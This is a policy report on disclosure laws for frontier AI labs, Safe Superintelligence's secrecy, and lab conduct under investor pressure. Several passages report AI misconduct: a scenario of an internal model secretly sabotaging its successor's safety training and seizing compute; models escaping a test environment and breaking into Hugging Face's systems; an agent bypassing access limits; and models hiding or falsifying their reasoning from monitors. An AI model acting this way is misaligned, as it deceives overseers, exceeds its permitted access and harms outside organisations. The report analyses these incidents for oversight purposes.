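The European Union's AI Act mainly uses a different trigger, placing a model on the market, which means first supplying a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The developer must then prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft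 and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software.

### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. But an executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

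Congress has considered several replacements. A House draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither had become law by early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the mix of state laws will survive the November elections but says a federal standard is possible once Democrats control both chambers in January. For now, labs can't be sure how long the state duties will last.

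### A lab with $10 billion and nothing to sell

Suppose a lab in California has raised $10 billion, has no revenue and has released nothing. It has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its researchers use the model every day. The training run would have used less than 3% of the lab's money. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, does about 400 trillion useful operations per second during training, so the run would take about 140 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $280 million.

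| Duty | Trigger | Does it apply to this lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents (California, and New York from 2027 if the model is used there) | Compute | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk (same) | Compute | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Compute | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework (both states) | Compute and revenue | No |
| Send summaries of internal-use risks (both states) | Compute and revenue | No |
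| Name owners of 5% or more (New York) | Compute and revenue | No |
| Publish a report on the model (both states) | Compute and deployment | No |
| Document and evaluate the model (EU) | Placing on the market | Probably not |
| Publish a prospectus | Selling shares to the public | No |

Even the duties that apply to this lab are weak. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation cover only large developers, so the law sets no fine if this lab hides an incident. New York's main penalties don't cover it either. The whistleblower rule may therefore matter most, because employees can enforce it in court themselves. But it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and a lab with no safety team may have few of them.

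The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins Anthropic described in its prospectus probably wouldn't qualify, since the company reported no injuries and no attempt to evade oversight.

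Suppose the lab releases a product in January 2027 and earns $2 billion that year. It would have to publish a basic report at launch, but it wouldn't become a large developer until January 2028, because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. Investors' money doesn't normally count as revenue, but interest on it might. A lab with $15 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $600 million a year in interest, and SB 53 doesn't define revenue precisely enough to show whether that would count.

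Ownership can also change the result. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled the lab, that company's revenue would count and the lab would qualify as large from the start. The revenue of a cloud company that held a 15% stake without control wouldn't count, even if the company supplied most of the lab's compute.

### Revenue, compute or spending?

For a lab funded by investors, revenue is a poor measure of both danger and ability to pay. The hypothetical lab could hire a compliance team with a few days' interest on its funding. Legislators still had reasons to use revenue. SB 53 aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a company with sales can more easily afford lawyers and safety staff. Revenue is also fairly easy to measure.

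The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 instead identified covered developers by how much they had spent on compute, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The hypothetical lab would have passed the $100 million threshold with a single training run. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a later amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For comparison, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

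A compute test has gaps too. California counts the operations used for each model, not a lab's total. A lab could run 50 separate experiments of 5 × 10²⁵ operations each, spend about $3.5 billion, and never count as a frontier developer. A test based on total spending would cover it, but a private lab's spending is hard to check from outside. The amount it raises would be easier to check, since companies usually report that on Form D.

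The reach of a fixed threshold also changes as compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute falls by a quarter each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $140 million today would cost about $44 million in four years, and the compute threshold would cover much smaller companies. A fixed dollar threshold would instead let labs use more compute before the law applied to them.

California may still close the gap left by its revenue test. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward, whether to update the definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced" ones. That wording would fit the hypothetical lab better than the current test does, but the legislature would have to change the law.

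### Models that never leave the lab

A model can be dangerous before customers get it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. A law that applies only after release does not cover this earlier period. The report focuses on two dangers from models that a lab uses itself.

In one scenario, a lab uses its best model to do AI research, and the model secretly pursues goals of its own. It might weaken the safety training of the next model or give itself access to more compute. Each new model speeds up the work on the one after it, so staff have less and less time to notice. In the other, the model does what its developers want, but the lab gains so much economic or political power that governments can't restrain it, and outsiders don't find out in time because the lab released nothing.

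The report relies more on scenarios than on cases because outsiders in early 2025 had little evidence of how labs used their internal models. Anthropic later decided that it met its own threshold for faster AI research, which makes the first half of the first scenario more plausible but isn't evidence that any model has sabotaged its successor.

Stix and colleagues point out that regulation in other dangerous industries applies before any sale. A laboratory that studies deadly viruses, for example, needs safety rules even if it never sells anything. For AI, they recommend that companies test models for scheming before using them internally, limit which staff and systems can use a model and for what, and have an internal board approve its use. They also recommend sharing selected information with governments and making emergency plans with them.

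American state laws soon adopted part of this idea by requiring large developers' safety frameworks to cover internal use. The EU AI Act is less clear. It generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its introduction also says that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But a lab that uses an internal model to write code for its commercial products may not fit that description. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act could cover internal use and weighs them against the research exemptions. The hypothetical lab has no commercial products, so it has a stronger case for exemption than Anthropic or OpenAI.

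Labs' practices still lag behind these proposals. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. It also said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executives' agreement.

### Why some secrecy is reasonable

Labs have good reasons not to publish everything. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying for its training and may be able to remove its safeguards. A detailed description of a lab's security could help a thief, and a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon in a test could help someone repeat it. Keeping trade secrets can help safety as well as profit, because a leak may shrink the lead that gives a lab time for precautions.

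But security doesn't justify withholding everything. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their weights, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think this much disclosure weakens security little or not at all. Publishing the total cost of a training run could help a competitor, but it is also hard to see how it would help a terrorist.

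The usual compromise is to give sensitive information to a regulator or auditor in confidence. Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if they explain the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. California will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved, so the agencies may have to leave out the most useful details.

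Confidential reports are also useful only if the reader can question them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that developers write themselves, and SB 53 doesn't give it the power to inspect models or run its own tests. New York's office will be able to charge large developers for its costs, which should help it hire experts.

An outside auditor could check more. METR did so with Anthropic's August risk report, but only because Anthropic chose to show METR the unredacted version. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original RAISE bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. Under the state laws, a large developer only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how far they were involved in assessing a new model, a requirement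 that doesn't apply to the hypothetical lab.

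## Safe Superintelligence: a well-funded lab that publishes almost nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) closely resembles the hypothetical lab with $10 billion and nothing to sell. The company, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, has raised about $8 billion since 2024 without releasing a model, a product or a research paper.

### From the founding to NVIDIA's investment

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Seven months earlier, Sutskever had voted with other OpenAI directors to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, a decision that lasted only days. The founders wanted to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, without selling weaker models first. "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product road map," they wrote in a statement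 quoted in Fortune (2024).

| Date | Main investors | Sum | Reported valuation | Slice sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global | $1B | $5B | 20% |
| Apr 2025 | Greenoaks | about $2B | $32B | about 6% |
| Jul 2026 | NVIDIA | $5B, according to an unnamed source | not announced | unknown |

SSI's reported valuation rose more than sixfold in about seven months, although OpenAI had asked its own investors not to fund the company. SSI had no revenue and some 20 employees at the time, so the valuation came to about $1.6 billion per employee. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet and NVIDIA had also joined as strategic investors. Alphabet's cloud business had just agreed to sell SSI Alphabet's AI chips, called TPUs, which SSI was using more than NVIDIA's.

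Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left at the end of June and joined Meta. In a message to staff and investors posted on the company's website (Safe Superintelligence, *Updates*, 2025), Sutskever wrote that SSI had the compute and the team it needed. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in November 2025 whether Gross would have left a lab that was making breakthroughs, Sutskever replied that the move had given Gross a lot of cash and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. Gross's departure is weak evidence about the research either way, since someone might leave a promising project for a large, certain payment.

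On July 27, 2026, SSI and NVIDIA announced a partnership and an investment by NVIDIA in SSI. SSI wrote that the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company disclosed the amount. Reuters reporter Deepa Seetharaman put it at $5 billion, citing an unnamed person briefed on the deal.

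Published figures for how much SSI had raised before NVIDIA's investment differ. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* gives around $7 billion, while CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* gives more than $3 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* gives about $2 billion. The best figure is $3 billion, because Sutskever gave it in November 2025 and it matches the two earlier rounds. Adding NVIDIA's reported $5 billion brings the total to $8 billion, unless SSI raised more in between without announcing it.

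### The August rumors

In early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On August 25, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model from a lab he didn't name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, connected the two claims because Casado's firm is an SSI investor.

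The rumors soon became more specific. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described an apparent breakthrough in which a model updates its weights while it reads a document. Current models, by contrast, keep new information only for the length of a conversation. The article's sources were unnamed experts and a Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company.

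SSI did not release a model in August. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that none had appeared by November 25. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), in an assessment dated November 14, also found no paper or public demonstration in SSI's 29-month history. Baker's date was wrong, and Casado may have been writing about another lab's model. Both men's firms own shares in SSI, so they gain if other people think it is close to a breakthrough.

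In August, FutureSearch gave SSI a 38% chance of publishing something before the end of 2026. By late November it had cut this to 3%, and it gave a 40% chance that SSI would show the public nothing through 2028. These forecasts warrant some caution because FutureSearch dates Sutskever's conversation with Patel to July 2026, eight months after it took place, and treats his remarks as a new sign that SSI might release something.

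### What outsiders know

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is most open about its aims. On its website, it promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It says it will advance its AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that "our safety always remains ahead".

SSI hasn't published a definition of "safe", a test that its AI would have to pass, or a safety framework, and it hasn't named an outside evaluator. Its website consists of a short mission statement and a page of updates, which covers little besides fundraising, Gross's departure and the NVIDIA deal. SSI may have detailed safety rules that it hasn't published, but without a public measure of safety, outsiders can't tell whether safety is ahead of capabilities.

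Sutskever came closest to a definition in his conversation with Patel, when he proposed building an AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making one care only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so the criterion might not keep humans in control. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems, but wasn't sure how to impose it. These answers are the most detailed account the public has, but they were exploratory, and it would be unfair to treat them as SSI's safety plan.

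Outsiders know the general subject of SSI's research. Sutskever thinks that today's models generalize much worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring every maneuver. Sutskever wants to find the principle that makes this possible. The result would be more like an eager 15-year-old who could learn any job than a finished expert. When Patel asked how a machine could learn this way, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

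SSI has named its main investors, but it publishes no accounts and hasn't disclosed what it spends on compute. The valuation at which NVIDIA invested is also unknown. $5 billion would have bought 13.5% of SSI if investors still valued it at $32 billion before the deal, but only 5% if the post-money valuation was $100 billion.

Outsiders know least about SSI's internal models. The company hasn't even confirmed that it has one. Its statement that its research is "worth scaling" suggests that it has run smaller experiments with good results, but outsiders don't know how capable those systems are or what SSI's staff use them for.

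### What NVIDIA was able to check

NVIDIA (2026) wrote in the announcement that it entered the partnership with SSI "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". That access is the only outside check on SSI's work that either company has described. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) called the deal "something of a public validation" for SSI.

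NVIDIA hasn't said who examined the research, whether they could run a model themselves or what they found. According to Seetharaman's sources, the deal came together within weeks. That is little time to evaluate a new approach to machine learning, though NVIDIA had been a shareholder for more than a year and may already have known something about the work.

Investors want to know whether a lab's method will keep improving with more compute and whether their shares will gain value. NVIDIA also had an interest as a chip supplier, because the deal moves a customer away from Google's chips. Globes expects SSI to return the investment to NVIDIA by buying its processors, which would be another case of circular spending. At NVIDIA's profit margin of about 75%, $5 billion in purchases would earn it $3.75 billion in profit.

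A safety reviewer would look for different things, such as whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is monitoring it, or whether staff could shut it down. If SSI's system learned ten times faster than its rivals' models, that would be excellent news for a shareholder, but it would give a safety reviewer reason to run many more tests before anyone gave the system more compute.

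NVIDIA's investment makes it less likely that SSI has nothing to show, because the company employs many AI researchers who would probably notice. But NVIDIA has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and $5 billion is only about 0.1% of its stock market value. It can afford to back several labs with incompatible ideas and be wrong about most of them. FutureSearch likewise treats the announcement as a commercial partner's endorsement rather than an independent assessment.

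The deal may also spread some of SSI's knowledge, a risk with any funder that also supplies rivals. The companies agreed to collaborate on NVIDIA's current and future computing platforms, using SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI", in the announcement's words. If NVIDIA changed its chips to suit SSI's method, other labs could benefit from the change or work out part of the reason for it.

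### Sutskever's reasons for working quietly

Sutskever's main argument is that a lab with products has to join a "rat race" that forces it into difficult trade-offs, while a lab without them can concentrate on research and come out when it is ready. He also told Patel that SSI's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and need engineers and salespeople for their products. This leaves them with research budgets closer to SSI's than the headline sums suggest.

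Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said OpenAI had to divide its compute among many projects. He also pointed out that important ideas have needed little compute to prove. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped create in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original paper on transformers, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

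He did accept that more compute helps to build the best possible system, so SSI's decision to seek ten times as much in 2026 is consistent with what he said in 2025, if the company now believes it has proved its idea. But the decision makes SSI more like other labs, because the company now depends on a large supplier and has announced a growth schedule.

By November 2025, Sutskever had also become less sure that SSI should go straight to superintelligence. Asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He saw two reasons to change course. The work might take a long time, since he expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, and people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. He now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and said this might affect SSI's plans.

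He said that even on the direct route, SSI would release its system gradually, and the open question was what to release first. But a lab could build a system in secret and then release it in small steps, and the first step might already be far beyond anything the public had used. SSI also can't learn about safety from users, because it has none. Patel noted that aircraft and the Linux operating system became reliable largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

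### Does the secrecy make the race safer?

The best defense of SSI is that it has removed two of the usual reasons to hurry. It has no customers waiting for a better model, and it gives rivals few results to match. If its 50 or so employees each cost $2 million per year, the $3 billion it had raised by 2025 would cover its $100 million annual payroll for 30 years, assuming it bought no compute. A lab in that position could stop an experiment that looked dangerous without losing revenue. Slowing down would cost Anthropic much more because of its enormous compute commitments.

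Secrecy may also delay imitation. Sutskever expects that when a lab shows an AI that learns like a person, its rivals won't know how it works, but they will know that something different is possible, "and that is information", and will try to find out how it was done. By showing nothing, SSI puts off that moment. In the simplest race model, teams also take the fewest risks when they know nothing about one another's capabilities.

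SSI has, however, announced that its research is worth scaling. Its largest known investor has vouched for it, and other investors have hinted at a breakthrough. Rivals therefore have a reason to worry but can't check these claims. Their situation is more like hearing Khrushchev boast about Soviet missiles than like having no information. There is no public sign that another lab has sped up because of SSI, though a lab that did probably wouldn't say so.

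Freedom from commercial pressure does not guarantee caution, and SSI's mission statement commits it to advancing capabilities as fast as possible. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. The report gives no source, but people who have invested billions very probably do ask about progress.

The most serious objection to SSI's secrecy is that if it has found a way to make AI reliably care about people, the labs releasing powerful models now could use it. Sutskever would probably answer that his method suits a different kind of AI, since he expects the current approach to stall. He may be right, but outside researchers can't judge whether any of the work applies to current models, or find mistakes in it. Sutskever predicted in 2025 that fierce competitors would increasingly cooperate on AI safety, and cited an early step by OpenAI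 and Anthropic. SSI probably couldn't contribute much to such cooperation without showing other labs some of its work.

SSI could keep all the benefits of its secrecy while sharing its work with governments or independent evaluators. A confidential safety review would create no product deadline and reveal nothing to rivals. SSI has already opened its research to NVIDIA, which shows that it can give outsiders access when it wants to.

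### Which laws apply to SSI

SSI is headquartered in California, so SB 53 is the most relevant law. SSI has no sales, and 4% interest on $8 billion would be $320 million a year, below the law's revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Nothing public suggests that NVIDIA or any other large company controls SSI. The law's main disclosure duties, which apply only to large developers, therefore almost certainly don't apply to it.

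If Meta's bid for SSI had succeeded, Meta's revenue would have counted toward the threshold, and SSI would have become a large developer as soon as it trained a big enough model. Private funding helped SSI stay independent, which incidentally leaves it with fewer disclosure duties.

It is unknown whether SSI has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It could have afforded a run of that size from its first funding round, given the earlier estimate of about $140 million. Sutskever's remark in July 2026 that SSI had research worth scaling up suggests that its largest runs were still to come, and ten times as much compute makes it more likely that one of them will cross the threshold. SSI would then have the law's few duties for smaller frontier developers, but it wouldn't have to announce that it had crossed the threshold.

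The other triggers depend on a release or a public share sale, and SSI has had neither. If SSI let a few investors test a model in August, as rumored, that probably wouldn't have counted as a release.

Federal checks have also come around the time of release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Officials could privately ask SSI for similar access, but SSI has no launch date to prompt the request.

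### A similar lab that released its model

SSI has raised billions of dollars while showing the public almost nothing. We can't infer from one case how often investors would accept this, especially since few founders have Sutskever's record. Nor is it evidence that money made the lab secretive, because SSI had chosen to work quietly before its first round. The funding let it continue that policy.

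SSI had published nothing 29 months after its founding. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started in February 2025, also raised billions before it had a model of its own, and Andreessen Horowitz and NVIDIA invested in both labs. But Thinking Machines launched a paid service for customizing open models within eight months. In July 2026, 17 months after its founding, it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download.

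NVIDIA's money doesn't seem to account for the difference. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) reports that in March NVIDIA made a new investment in Thinking Machines and agreed to supply it with at least one gigawatt of computing power. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI in 2028 is a quarter of a gigawatt. Thinking Machines released Inkling four months after the investment, when it should have become more closed if large investments from NVIDIA made labs secretive.

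Thinking Machines had less to lose by publishing than SSI. It sells a service that becomes more useful when developers can work with its models. Much of its method was also already public, because it based Inkling's design on a published Chinese model and trained Inkling partly on text generated by another. SSI believes it has found something new. If it released the weights of a model built on that discovery, rivals could study how the model works and might copy it quickly.

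## How labs have behaved under investor pressure

Sutskever wants to keep SSI out of the market because he thinks competition forces a lab into bad compromises. OpenAI and Anthropic have had customers, rivals and impatient investors for years. His claim can be partly checked against five episodes between November 2023 and November 2026 in which a lab had financial reasons to do one thing and safety reasons to do another.

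### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. The board was free to do this because its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, and even Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, which put the sale in doubt. The sale valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Within days, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to join him there unless the board resigned. OpenAI took him back after five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and the share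 sale later went ahead.

Helen Toner, one of those three, said on a podcast in 2024 that some employees supported Altman because they were about to make a lot of money from the sale. She also mentioned loyalty to colleagues and fear of job loss or retaliation. Microsoft had publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who joined it, so staff had less to lose than the valuation suggests.

OpenAI's board may have fired Sam Altman in 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI risk. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision for OpenAI, and according to the company's summary, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the speed of development. The episode is better evidence of how staff can limit a board's power. The board had full legal control but couldn't use it once nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main supplier. A board that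 tried to stop a dangerous project might face the same threat, and staff who expect to become rich from their shares would have an extra reason to make that threat.

### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead OpenAI's $40 billion round, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't change its legal structure by the end of the year. Investors in the October 2024 round could also ask for their money back if the restructuring took more than two years. Under the old structure, the nonprofit controlled the business and investors' profits were limited. The earliest investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in.

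OpenAI's restructuring plan would originally have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the mission. But the limit on profits is gone, and the Foundation started with 26% of the shares, compared with about 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors. The early 2026 funding round would have diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22%, though its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

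The nonprofit therefore kept formal control of the company. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at first, so the Foundation could overrule the company only if its directors were willing to reverse decisions they had made on the company's board.

SoftBank's condition made delay very expensive for OpenAI, but it can't explain why the company wanted to restructure, since OpenAI was already planning to. SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit kept control, so investors seem to have cared more about unlimited returns than about who appoints the board. Two state officials had more visible influence over control of OpenAI than SoftBank did with its $20 billion.

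### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

In July 2025, WIRED published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He was unhappy that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wanted the investors to have no control over the company, but recognized that the prospect of more money later could give them influence anyway. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round that September, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX joined the next one.

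Amodei's message is unusually direct evidence that the need for capital changed a lab's conduct, because he gave that need as his reason and wasn't writing for the public. However, the message concerns whose money to take, not how carefully to build AI. Amodei also has a principled case for staying at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. But this argument can justify almost any concession that keeps the company in the lead.

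Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, less than two weeks after it announced its $30 billion round. Since 2023 it had promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. The new version no longer committed it to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

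There is no public evidence that investors asked Anthropic to change its safety pledge, though the timing may look suspicious. A lab with no outside investors would still have had to worry about rivals. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, raised a different objection, telling Axios that the race might not have escalated if AI companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

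Around the same time, Anthropic turned down demands from the US Defense Department. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk, and that within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic was evidently willing to risk government revenue, though it also benefited when its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart over the following days.

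By September, Amodei was calling for slower progress, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He wrote that limits on the speed of progress would require other companies to take part, and that some kinds of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus and thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

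Critics had a less generous explanation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market. A general slowdown would protect its lead. But in the contest model, labs are better off if they all cut back together, while a lab that cuts back alone loses ground. A lab sincerely worried about safety would therefore ask for the same thing as one that wanted to protect its position.

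### When labs did stop

Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it began to stop work in the summer of 2026. In July, several of its models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown security flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people had turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

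OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to early signs that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18.

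OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates a second, broader pause to September. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, one agent had bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access and used public chatbot services, exposing users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorized access to government websites.

| Lab | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Trigger |
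|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Agents that got around access limits |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given on September 28 | Unauthorized behavior in a more persistent model |
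| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, disclosed November 30 | No incident |

These pauses show that a lab worth nearly a trillion dollars can stop, which disproves the strongest version of the claim about investor pressure. But OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later told the public that the September pause had hurt it competitively.

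But the pauses were short. By September 1, two weeks after announcing the first one, OpenAI was saying it would soon release Astra broadly, with the most powerful hacking abilities limited to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The model was out by September 11. OpenAI also acted after its models had already broken into other organizations' systems, when continuing as before could have led to lawsuits, new rules and lost customers. A company hoping to go public has good financial reasons to avoid another break-in, so OpenAI's financial interests may have favored caution.

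Politics may have mattered too. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 Astra delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI was also short of compute. In September it temporarily closed its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan to new subscribers because Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. When customers are waiting for chips, a lab gives up less by pausing training, because at least some of the idle chips can serve those customers. The safety reasons could still be true, but the pauses could have been smaller sacrifices than they looked.

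Anthropic had seen no need to pause in August. Its risk report concluded that it could continue with its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of OpenAI and Anthropic's usual roles. Anthropic's own delay is in one way better evidence of caution, because no incident forced it. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He gave the length of the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

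Investors valued OpenAI nearly 50% higher in November than in March, so they didn't visibly punish it for the pauses. OpenAI had hoped for an even higher valuation, but nobody has shown that the pauses kept it from getting one.

### Models that staff don't want released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared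 executives would choose profits over safety.

A researcher named Marks, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that the most senior employees were the most worried (Fortune, 2026).

It's hard to know how widespread these views are. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. The employees also mostly described what they feared executives would do, and the companies hadn't released the models in question when Mills' article appeared. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

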